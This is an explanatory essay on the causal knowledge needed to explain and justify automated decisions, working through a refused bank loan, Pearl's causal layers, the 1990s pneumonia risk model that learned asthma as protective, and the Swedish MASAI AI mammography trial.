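# How much causal understanding is needed to account for automated decisions

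## What an account of a decision requires, and the kinds of causal knowledge

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes or largely determines about a person or a situation. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, hospitals to rank patients, and public agencies to select families or benefit claims for closer review. Many of these systems contain a model, which is a formula that a computer has fitted to records of past cases. The people who run a model can often say how frequently it is right, but many of them cannot say why it gives a particular result. People have long disagreed about whether they need to.

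For example, a woman might apply to her bank for a loan. Her file records her income, her debts, how long she has held her job and how often she has moved house in the last three years. The bank's model, fitted to the repayment records of earlier borrowers, puts her chance of default above the bank's limit, and the bank turns her down.

Several people may now want answers to different questions. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observe that someone in her position tends to ask whether the treatment is fair and what she could do differently next time, while the builders of a system ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law. The bank's auditor will ask questions closer to the builders', such as how often applicants with her score default and whether anyone has checked recently. A judge hearing a discrimination complaint has to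 find out whether her sex or origin affected the result, perhaps through another entry in the file, and whether the bank had good grounds for its rule.

"The algorithm returned a no" doesn't help people who want to understand a decision. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, compare that reply with a parent's "because I said so", which appeals to authority and gives no insight into how the result came about. In their view, a reason becomes an explanation only when it fits the purpose of the person asking and lets that person act in a more informed way. For example, if someone in a physics class asks why a car is red, the answer is a wavelength. If the owner usually dislikes red and a friend asks, the answer is that the dealer had no other colour left.

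### Answering to a forum

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify what it did, and a forum, which can question the actor and judge the answer. The actor may then face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The consequences can be a fine, a resignation or a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but still gets people redress. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential because it distinguishes being held to account for a decision from supplying information about it without commitment.

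Bovens wrote about European public bodies, and researchers now apply his definition to AI. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) start from that definition and Maranke Wieringa's 2020 adaptation of it, in which several actors answer for a system's design, use and outcomes. They point out that software has no legal personality, so it cannot be the actor. In the loan case, the actor is the bank, and perhaps also the firm that built the model.

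According to Bovens, account giving usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum asks questions, and the forum passes judgement. A bank that published its source code would not yet have accounted for anything, since transparency does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the code. The questioning stage also exposes gaps in the actor's knowledge. A bank can draft a refusal letter in advance, but it is harder to prepare for an applicant who asks whether the decision would have been the same without her last house move.

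The forum needs to hear both an explanation of the decision and a justification for it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists among the tasks of accountability "establishing facts and assigning causality" and applying standards to conduct and to the reasons given for it. The causal task requires an explanation of what produced the decision, while applying standards requires a justification, meaning the reasons why the decision was acceptable, whatever produced it.

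### Explanation and justification

Computer scientists ran into this difference early. William Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) describes trials of an MIT program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and put their questions aloud to an experimenter. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure, which software could answer by turning its own code into English. One asked why it was recommending a temporarily lower dose. The experimenter had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The trials were informal and were not formally analyzed, but they showed that the program could work from the instruction to lower the dose without the medical fact behind it.

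Swartout uses "justification" to mean an explanation of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its field. Doctors expect the same of human consultants, who must be able to show that their advice rests on sound medical knowledge. To provide such justifications, he built the advisor from two separate stores of knowledge. The "domain model" held the facts of the field, including causal ones. For example, low potassium in the blood makes it more likely that another part of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, a change that digitalis can also cause as a toxic effect. The "domain principles" held the methods, such as how to allow for factors that make a patient sensitive to a drug. A second program combined the two into a working advisor and recorded each step, and this record served as the justification.

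This works where people derive the rules from what they know about causes. A model fitted to loan records has no such derivation to keep, because nobody used a principle of banking to set the formula's weight for moving house.

Swartout thought this matters even if the results are good, because rules that do well in most cases may fail in unusual ones. A user who can see the grounds for a rule has some chance of noticing that they don't apply to the case at hand.

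Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, separate explanation from justification more sharply. They borrow from philosophy a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An American appeals judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors, not what really moved the trial judge. They want mach`decisions` reviewed in the same way. In their view, the person affected has a claim to a justification, and a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. They also show that a perfect explanation may justify nothing. For example, nobody should accept a procedure for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors and then cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, even if the procedure is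 simple, fully open and understood by everyone.

The distinction is sound, but justification depends on causes more than the conclusion suggests, as the paper's own examples show. Babic and colleagues concede in a note that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to the appeals judge. In another example, doctors facing a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to go without treatment. The rule may be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but it may well be unjustified if the measure of sickness misses more cases among Black patients. Moral reasoning can't determine which of these is true, because that is a question about causes.

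A faithful explanation names the factors that did produce the output, not merely plausible ones. Besold and Uckelman hold that an explanation need only approximate the truth. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to try next, but a judge who must decide whether nationality affected the result needs a faithful explanation, because an approximation could leave out the factor in dispute.

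### Four levels of causal knowledge

People who say that they "understand" the refusal may have any of four things in mind.

| Level | What someone knows | On the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Which outputs go with which inputs | The bank refuses most applicants who have moved house recently |
| 2. Intervention | What would change if one factor changed and the others stayed fixed | With the moves struck from her file and nothing else altered, the bank would have lent |
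| 3. Mechanism in the system | The steps by which the program turns a file into an output | Each move adds so much to the risk figure, and more if the job is new |
| 4. Causes in the world | Why the inputs bear on the event that the model predicts | Moving uses up savings, or else insecure work leads both to moves and to missed payments |

The first three rows concern causes in the system, which make the machine give its output. The last concerns causes in the world, which make borrowers repay or default. The levels require progressively more understanding, but knowledge at one level does not necessarily include knowledge at the levels below it. An economist might understand default very well without knowing anything about the bank's program. Likewise, a bank that refused everyone with two recent moves would know its mechanism completely but might have no idea why movers default.

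One can also know what an intervention would do without knowing the mechanism. An engineer can change one entry in a file, rerun the program and look at the output without reading the code. Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish work that shows how a model functions internally from work that shows how it behaved in a given case. Much of the second kind fits a simple model around a single decision. The widely used method LIME, for example, builds a straight-line formula that gives the same answer as the original model for one applicant, and the formula's weights are then presented as the explanation. Babic and colleagues compare this to a line that touches a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. The weights reported to one applicant would be wrong for another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that the simple model can answer "what if" questions within the region where it matches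 the original. Outside that region its answers are misleading, so the recipient needs to know where the boundary lies.

### Why correlation does not settle what would change

The step people most often take without noticing is from association to intervention. A calculation with invented figures shows what goes wrong.

Suppose an auditor has a log of 1,000 loan applications. The bank refused 400 of the 500 applicants who had recently moved house (80%) and 100 of the 500 who had not (20%). Two very different programs could have produced this log, even though it looks as if moving house leads to refusal.

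In one case, the program penalises moves. It refuses a fifth of all applicants on other grounds, which are equally common among movers and stayers, and the penalty raises the refusal rate among movers to four fifths. In the other case, the program ignores moves and refuses everyone in a short-term job. There are 500 such people, and 400 of them have moved recently, since people in short-term jobs move more. The log of moves and refusals is identical in both cases.

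Suppose the auditor now removes the moves from every file, leaves the rest unchanged, and reruns the program. Refusals will fall from 500 to 200 if the program penalises moves, but stay at 500 if its decisions depend only on jobs. Before the rerun, "the program penalises moves" is a causal hypothesis, a proposed cause that fits what the auditor has seen but has not yet been tested against rival explanations. If refusals do fall to 200, it becomes a verified causal claim, because it has passed a test that it could have failed and that its main rival does fail.

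The auditor could have made progress without the rerun by comparing movers with stayers in the same kind of job. This requires a log that records jobs and an auditor who suspects that jobs matter, which the correlation alone doesn't show.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this into a general scheme, which he sets out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). It has three layers:

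- Association, or seeing. How likely is outcome *y* among cases where *x* is present? The notation is P(*y* | *x*).
- Intervention, or doing. How likely is *y* if someone brings *x* about? This is P(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" marks that *x* was set from outside instead of arising in the usual way.
- Counterfactual, or imagining. Given what did happen in this case, what would have happened had *x* been different?

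In the auditor's log, the chance of refusal for an applicant who has not moved is 20%, whichever program is running. If someone sets the number of moves to zero, the chance of refusal is 20% under one program and 50% under the other. Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one layer requires information from that layer or a higher one. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, similarly says that observations at a lower layer leave the answers at higher layers almost entirely undetermined.

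Pearl's three layers, which are distinct from the four levels in the table, sort questions by type. All three types can be asked about a bank's program or about the lives of its borrowers. An ordinary credit model works in the bottom layer, where it estimates how often people with a file like hers have defaulted. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that standard machine learning models can generally handle only questions of observation. Answering questions in the higher layers requires a causal model of the subject and methods designed for those questions.

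For causes in the system, this limit is often easy to get around, because we can experiment on a program. If it always gives the same output for the same file, rerunning the applicant's own file with one entry changed even answers the counterfactual about her, such as whether the bank would have lent to her that day had she not moved. Turning the result into advice takes some care, because the rerun holds everything else fixed, whereas her job record, income and debts will also change if she stays put for two years.

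Causes in the world are harder to establish. In the survey's example, it is hard to tell whether a particular aspirin cured a particular headache, because the headache might have gone away anyway. Similarly, the bank can't observe whether the woman, or anyone else it refused, would have repaid a loan, because it never lent to them. The direct way to learn about such people is to act, for instance by lending to a few of them and waiting to see whether they repay. Some learning programs, known as bandits, work this way, trying out actions and adjusting to the results. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives bandits as its example of machine learning in the layer of doing, and it places ordinary training on records in the layer of seeing.

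### Tested accuracy

The bank can also defend its model without referring to causes. Before fitting the formula, it can set aside the files of several thousand earlier borrowers, then compare the model's predictions with what those people did. If one in four of the borrowers in her risk band defaulted, and the bank's limit is one in ten, the auditor has solid evidence for judging the model. This is tested accuracy, a measured record of correct results on a defined task.

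A record of success should not be added to the table as a fifth level, because it shows only how often the model is right, not what produced a given output or what would change it. A model can have a good record even if nobody has any of the knowledge listed in the table, and a program whose mechanism is completely understood can have a terrible one. The record may be enough to answer the auditor's question, but it doesn't help answer the applicant's question about what to do next.

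Babic and colleagues defend trust without understanding with the example of paracetamol. People have relied on it for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. The example is a good argument against demanding mechanisms, but a weaker analogy for a predictive model. In a randomised trial, researchers give the drug to some people and withhold it from others, so a successful trial establishes the effect of an intervention, namely taking the drug. The bank's test on past borrowers establishes only that certain files and certain outcomes go together. Both are evidence, but the trial justifies giving the drug to relieve pain, while the bank's test justifies expecting defaults at a certain rate among borrowers like those it tested.

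### The knack and the art

The argument over whether success is enough without an explanation began some 2,400 years ago with Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates contrasts the doctor with the cook. The doctor has investigated the nature of the patient and the cause of medical procedures, and can give an account of both. The cook relies on routine and keeps only "a memory of what is wont to result" (W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation). Socrates therefore refuses to call cookery an art and calls it a "habitude", or in other translations a "knack".

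Socrates complains that cooks aim at pleasure instead of health, and that they cannot give the cause of what they do. A cook who cared only for health, and who remembered every meal and its effects, would escape the first complaint but not the second. The bank's model is in much the same position. Socrates also warns that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before an audience of children over which of them understood good and bad food, the doctor would starve. An account can win over its audience without being true, and this becomes easier the less the audience knows.

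Aristotle values experience more highly in the *Metaphysics*. A person with experience knows that a certain remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others when they had a certain illness. A person who has mastered the art judges that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution, and knows why. Aristotle finds experience in no way inferior for action, and says that people with experience do better than people with theory alone, because a doctor treats Callias, not mankind in general. The *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.7) makes the same point about food. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome probably will. Aristotle says one should have both kinds of knowledge, but should prefer the second if one can have only one. At least one modern defence of opaque medical software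 relies on this passage.

Aristotle nonetheless ranks the art above experience as a form of knowledge, and compares workers who do not know the causes of what they do to fire, which burns without knowing anything. He takes the ability to teach as the sign of knowledge. Teaching makes a demand similar to that of answering to a court, since the teacher has to put the grounds into words that someone else can examine. So for Aristotle, a practitioner who does not know the causes can have nearly everything needed to get results, but cannot explain why they occur. Callias might have wanted that explanation if the remedy had harmed him.

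Aristotle thought that general judgements and knowledge of causes arrive together. A trained model applies one formula to every applicant, but doesn't provide knowledge of why the formula holds. It still goes further than the man in Aristotle's example, who remembers that a treatment helped Callias and other individual patients but has no general rule.

### Where rules of thumb occur

A rule of thumb from cases is an expectation that certain things go together, learned from many cases without knowing why they do. An automated decision can involve such rules in two places.

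One is the trained model, whose fitted weights amount to a very large collection of rules of thumb about borrowers, such as "borrowers with files like this one tend to miss payments." These rules hold as long as borrowers keep behaving as they did in the records. A change in the economy can make them inaccurate even if no one at the bank has changed the program.

The other is the person who has watched the model work, such as a loan officer who has seen several thousand scores and come to expect certain results. She may tell a colleague that the model scores the self-employed too low, or that she ignores it for people just back from abroad. Because her rules are about the model rather than about borrowers, they can also fail when the supplier replaces it overnight. They may well help her catch errors, but as explanations of any single refusal they are causal hypotheses at best. The model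 may mark down self-employment itself, or the self-employed customers of her branch may carry more debt. She could find out in an afternoon if the bank let her rerun some files with that entry changed. The model's own rules about borrowers can't be checked so quickly, because nobody can change one fact about a borrower's life and see what would have happened.

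## The pneumonia risk model: an accurate correlation that could mislead a doctor

In the mid-1990s, American researchers built computer models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted deaths well, but the researchers decided not to use the most accurate one on patients because a simpler model had produced a rule that would have been dangerous to follow. People now cite the case on both sides of the argument over whether doctors need to understand the software they use.

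### Eight methods and one assumption

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify as many patients as possible who could safely stay at home, where care costs less and people are usually more comfortable. Pneumonia affected more than three million people a year in the United States at the time, and in 1987 it led to over 900,000 hospital admissions. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the project, which Caruana had worked on. They add that hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, so a low-risk patient may be safer at home.

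The researchers had the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia admitted to 78 hospitals. About 11% of them died. Each record held 46 facts, such as the patient's age, temperature, blood results and history of asthma. The researchers fitted their models to 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. They compared eight methods, including logistic regression (a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted factors), a neural network (which passes the facts through layers of adjustable weights) and a program that wrote if-then rules.

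In the main test, the researchers took the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. Among roughly the 30% rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

The neural network did better on another measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Caruana and colleagues report that on one set of pneumonia records the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 records described above, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

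These tests did not fully match the decision doctors had to make, because the records covered only people in hospital and the doctors wanted to know who would be safe at home. Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. The ideal evidence would have come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but they considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home. They suggested giving the finished model to some doctors and not to others, then comparing their patients' outcomes.

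### The asthma rule

The rule-writing program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that this seemed odd even to people without medical training, and that the team asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as urgent cases, often sending them straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

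The rule therefore described the records correctly, but a doctor who used it to decide admissions would have sent asthmatics home without the care that lowered their risk of dying.

The doctors' answer was a causal hypothesis. Neither of Caruana's accounts describes anyone checking it, for example by counting how many of the asthmatics in the records had gone to intensive care. It was still a good enough reason to hold the model back, because doing so would have done little harm if the doctors were wrong. But the hypothesis was not enough to show how many asthmatics would die at home.

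The researchers were confident that the neural network had learned the same pattern, although they couldn't see it in the weights. They could have fixed that one fault, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatics. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers abandoned the network because they couldn't know what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and do well, and a network trained on their results might then advise against admitting them. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had also given asthma a protective weight, but one they could see and change.

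In Bovens's terms, the project meeting served as a forum, and the network lost its place in the planned clinical trial as a result.

### What the records could not show

An example with invented figures shows which fact was missing. Suppose that of 1,000 people with asthma who catch pneumonia, 200 would die with ordinary hospital care and 50 would die with intensive care. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so they give all 1,000 intensive care, and 50 die. Among pneumonia patients without asthma, who receive ordinary care, 100 in every 1,000 die.

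A model fitted to these records will predict a risk of 5% for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else. Both figures are correct, and a test on new patients from the same hospitals would confirm them. Suppose a hospital uses the model to free up beds and sends the asthmatics home first because their predicted risk is lowest. Care at home is at best as good as ordinary hospital care, so at least 200 of them die instead of 50.

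The records don't show how many asthmatics would die without intensive care. In Pearl's notation, they give P(death | asthma) = 0.05, but the doctor needs P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)), which is 0.20. No asthmatic in the records received ordinary care, so the records can't provide the second figure. They would look the same if asthma protected people and 50 in 1,000 asthmatics would die with either kind of care. Ten million more records would make the 5% more precise but would not show whether the death rate under ordinary care was 5% or 20%.

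The figure has to come from elsewhere. A hospital might have records from a time when it ran out of intensive care beds and treated some asthmatics on an ordinary ward, or doctors might be able to estimate the figure from what they know about asthma and the lungs.

An asthmatic patient with pneumonia would want to know why she will be safe if the hospital sends her home. Her doctor could truthfully say that patients like her rarely die of pneumonia, but that wouldn't answer her question, because those patients were treated in intensive care.

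Real records will include a few asthmatics who received ordinary care, but counting deaths among them doesn't solve the problem, because doctors may have chosen the mildest cases. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar difficulty in a heart disease model fitted to the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one example patient, a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives an 11% risk of heart disease or stroke within five years. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. As with the loan applicant's file, the change shows how the program treats the entry, but it isn't a reason for her to stop taking her tablets. The likely explanation is that doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, a risk factor the model did not include.

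### A model that doctors can read and edit

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a method that was readable and also accurate. They went back to the 14,199 records and fitted a generalised additive model, which calculates a patient's risk as a sum:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each *f* is a curve for a single factor, which the computer fits to the records. These curves can take almost any shape, whereas logistic regression allows only straight lines. A doctor can see from the graph for age how much the model adds or subtracts at every age. A fuller version, GA2M, also has terms for pairs of factors, such as age and cancer, which the doctor can view as heat maps. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs.

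The scores are log odds, so a total score of *s* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The baseline is about −2.2, which matches an average death rate of about 10%. According to the published graphs, being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds 1 or slightly more. If an 86-year-old has such a fever and the other terms cancel out, the total is about −0.85, which means a 30% chance of dying.

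On this problem, at least, choosing a readable model no longer meant giving up accuracy. On the test patients, GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, and the version without pairs had 0.854. Logistic regression had 0.843. Random forests and LogitBoost, whose results are much harder to read, had 0.846 and 0.849. Caruana later said the new model was as accurate as the best neural networks the team had trained in the 1990s.

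Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the team had not noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got faster and more aggressive care, and wanted someone to investigate before changing the model's terms. The heart rate graph showed a separate problem with the data. The records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because the database entered normal values as zero.

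A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can delete it, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall. Choosing a new value is harder. In the invented example, the asthma term would be about −0.75 relative to other patients. Setting it to zero would put asthmatics' predicted risk at 10%, half of the 20% they would face with ordinary care. The right value is about +0.81, but someone would already have to know about the 200 deaths to work that out.

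*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, resets asthmatics' risk to average and calls the edit conservative because their risk arguably should be higher. According to Caruana, deleting asthma from the records before training would not solve the problem, because other entries that often go with asthma, such as wheezing, could carry some of the same pattern. He recommends keeping the factor in the model, where people can see and correct it.

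*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) raises a more basic objection to these repairs. The model was fitted to estimate how likely patients are to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely patients are to survive without it. Adjusting the weights that look strange doesn't change what the rest of the model estimates. No one would see anything strange about a patient whose low risk depends on ordinary hospital treatment.

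Developers can also apply medical knowledge before a model is trained on any outcomes. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) describes one such method, which uses published studies to constrain the weights of known risk factors because unconstrained training picks up patterns caused by treatment. This is more systematic than correcting a curve by eye, but both rely on causal knowledge from outside the hospital's records.

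### London's defence of accuracy

In 2019, the ethicist Alex John London argued instead that nothing was wrong with the model as a predictor. It estimated the risk of death under standard practice, which for asthmatics included intensive care, so their risk really was lower. In his view, the ranking looks biased only if the purpose is to allocate beds by how ill people are before treatment. Records of treated patients can't be expected to support that purpose for anyone, asthmatic or not, because everyone's results partly reflect the care they received.

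The same model might suit other purposes. London suggests using it to find groups of patients who die too often despite standard care and might benefit from extra care. Caruana says a health insurer setting prices would want to keep the asthma effect because it makes the forecasts more accurate. London proposes stating exactly what a model is for, testing its accuracy at that task, and discouraging other uses until someone has tested those too. He compares this to specifying which conditions doctors can prescribe a drug for.

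London also argues more broadly that doctors rarely have the nearly complete causal knowledge that lets structural engineers explain why a bridge will hold. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, they had better evidence that the treatment worked than for any theory of why. London cites Aristotle's remarks on experience in support.

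Plausible explanations have also done a lot of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, and the trial ended early.

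London argues that doctors are opaque too. They adjust a treatment for age, sex or other illnesses based on experience, and it is often unclear what information they used or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree. A rule against opaque software would therefore hold programs to a standard that doctors don't meet, and more patients could die if the permitted programs were less accurate than the banned ones. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a follow-up by the pneumonia researchers, still emphasises the importance of finding models with the highest possible predictive performance.

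London also warns that readable models encourage people to mistake associations for causes. Van Geloven and colleagues describe such a mistake during the covid-19 pandemic. A model fitted to the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom gave current smokers a lower risk of dying from covid than non-smokers. The researchers warned against a causal reading, but policy-makers at first thought smoking was protective, and France nearly excluded smokers from its shielding policies. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so its estimates for those diseases probably included some of the harm from smoking.

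Caruana and colleagues admit that it is tempting to read their graphs this way. For example, the risk of death jumps at about age 67, perhaps because people's health insurance and activity change when they retire, but the researchers don't claim to know whether this is the reason. They also point out that if someone added or removed a factor and retrained the model, the curves for the other factors could change.

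### Choosing the right use

London is right that an opaque model can be reliable for a well-defined task, and that people can be misled by a readable one. But his medical examples support a narrower conclusion than he draws. Doctors knew what happened when people took aspirin or paracetamol, whereas the pneumonia researchers had no comparable evidence about sending patients home.

Applying his rule about tested uses also requires some causal knowledge. Predicting deaths in hospital differs from deciding whom to admit because sending patients home changes their treatment, and treatment affects whether they die. Someone who didn't know this could look at the results for 4,352 test patients and honestly believe that the model had passed a test for admissions, since both tasks involve the same patients, the same 46 facts and the same outcome.

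This confusion is common among professionals. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. They accept that one option is not to use ordinary prediction models for treatment decisions, which is close to London's position. For models that do guide treatment, they want the builders to name the decision at the start and estimate the patient's risk under each option. Unless the data come from randomised trials, these estimates require causal assumptions and methods suited to them.

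London suggests that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple program would learn that asthmatics are at high risk without intensive care. This could work if enough asthmatics had gone without intensive care for reasons unrelated to how ill they were. It fails in the invented example because every asthmatic received intensive care. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) also warns that adding such factors to a model may not be enough, since treatment affects some of them.

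Deciding how to use a model, however, requires fairly modest causal knowledge. Cooper and colleagues could identify their assumption in 1997 because they knew where their records came from and what the doctors would do with the predictions. They didn't need to know how asthma affects the lungs, or how the neural network combined its weights.

The accuracy test couldn't show that the assumption was false, because hospitals had treated the test patients the same way as the training patients. The team found out because the program had written a rule in plain terms and the doctors who read it knew how hospitals treat asthma. London concludes that the case doesn't illustrate a need for readable models, but this is hard to reconcile with how the error was found. Lasko and colleagues agree with him that the main fault was applying the model to the wrong question, but they still credit the readable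 model with exposing it.

The trial that Cooper and colleagues proposed would have tested the right use of the model, but it might easily have missed the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors who have the model see 2,000 patients and send home all 50 who have asthma. About 10 of those 50 die instead of two or three. But about 200 of the 2,000 would have died anyway, and chance commonly moves that total by about 13 in either direction. The researchers would notice the extra deaths only if they counted the patients with asthma separately, and they would need some reason to do that.

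Reading a model also has limits. The rule-writing program produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody noticed that pattern for about twenty years, even though the neural network had probably learned it too. The doctors might have spotted it much sooner if someone had asked them which patients they rush to treat.

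## Breast screening and chest X-rays: what testing can show without an explanation

The pneumonia researchers had no evidence of what would happen if doctors acted on their model. Such evidence now exists for breast screening. Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without an AI program whose inner workings nobody can follow in detail, and counted the cancers in each group. Their trial is probably the strongest case for accepting an opaque system on its results alone. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, other researchers reported excellent results for programs that read chest X-rays, but they used a much weaker kind of test. Much of the programs' apparent accuracy came from details such as the lettering on the images.

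### The Swedish trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Lång (2023), presenting the trial's first safety results, cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading is also a lot of work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer, in programmes that are short of radiologists.

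The MASAI trial tested a way to save some of this work. It enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (2025). A neural network called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without the program.

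*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers and interval cancers combined. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared.

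| | With the program | Two radiologists, no program |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with the program found 29% more cancers, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The size of the trial mattered because the difference in cancer detection narrowly missed statistical significance after the first 80,033 women. At that point, the rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with the program and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

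Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, as their main outcome. If the extra cancers found at screening include dangerous ones, there should be fewer interval cancers later.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the true effect could be zero. Several news reports presented the reduction as an established benefit. The researchers had set out to show that the program would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did.

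The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%. Some signs suggest that the extra cancers did matter. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, says most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48). The trial has not reported whether fewer women died.

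### What the trial verified

The trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without the program, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. If one group had more cancers detected, the method of screening was the likely cause. In the terms used earlier, the trial verified a causal claim about an intervention: replacing double reading with this program and this reading rule, in these Swedish clinics, makes radiologists find more cancers.

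The claim covers the program, reading rule and radiologists together. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the marks on the images and how much from sending the riskiest images to two readers. It also doesn't show why the program scored a particular image 10.

The trial also does not show what would happen elsewhere. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* lists the researchers' caveats: the trial took place in one country, used one type of mammography machine and one AI program, and involved experienced radiologists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), an outside breast radiologist adds that the trial had no data on race or ethnicity.

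A woman who develops an interval cancer might ask why nobody saw it. Suppose only one radiologist read her mammogram because the program had scored it 7. The clinic could tell her this and justify the policy by pointing out that it finds more cancers than double reading did. A radiologist could look at the image again and say whether anything was visible. Nobody could tell her why the program gave it a 7, but whether she needs to know depends on what she is asking. If she wants to know whether the clinic was reckless, the trial is a good answer. If she suspects that the program does badly on breasts like hers, she needs results for women like her, not an average over 53,043 women.

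### Chest X-rays and the letters in the corner

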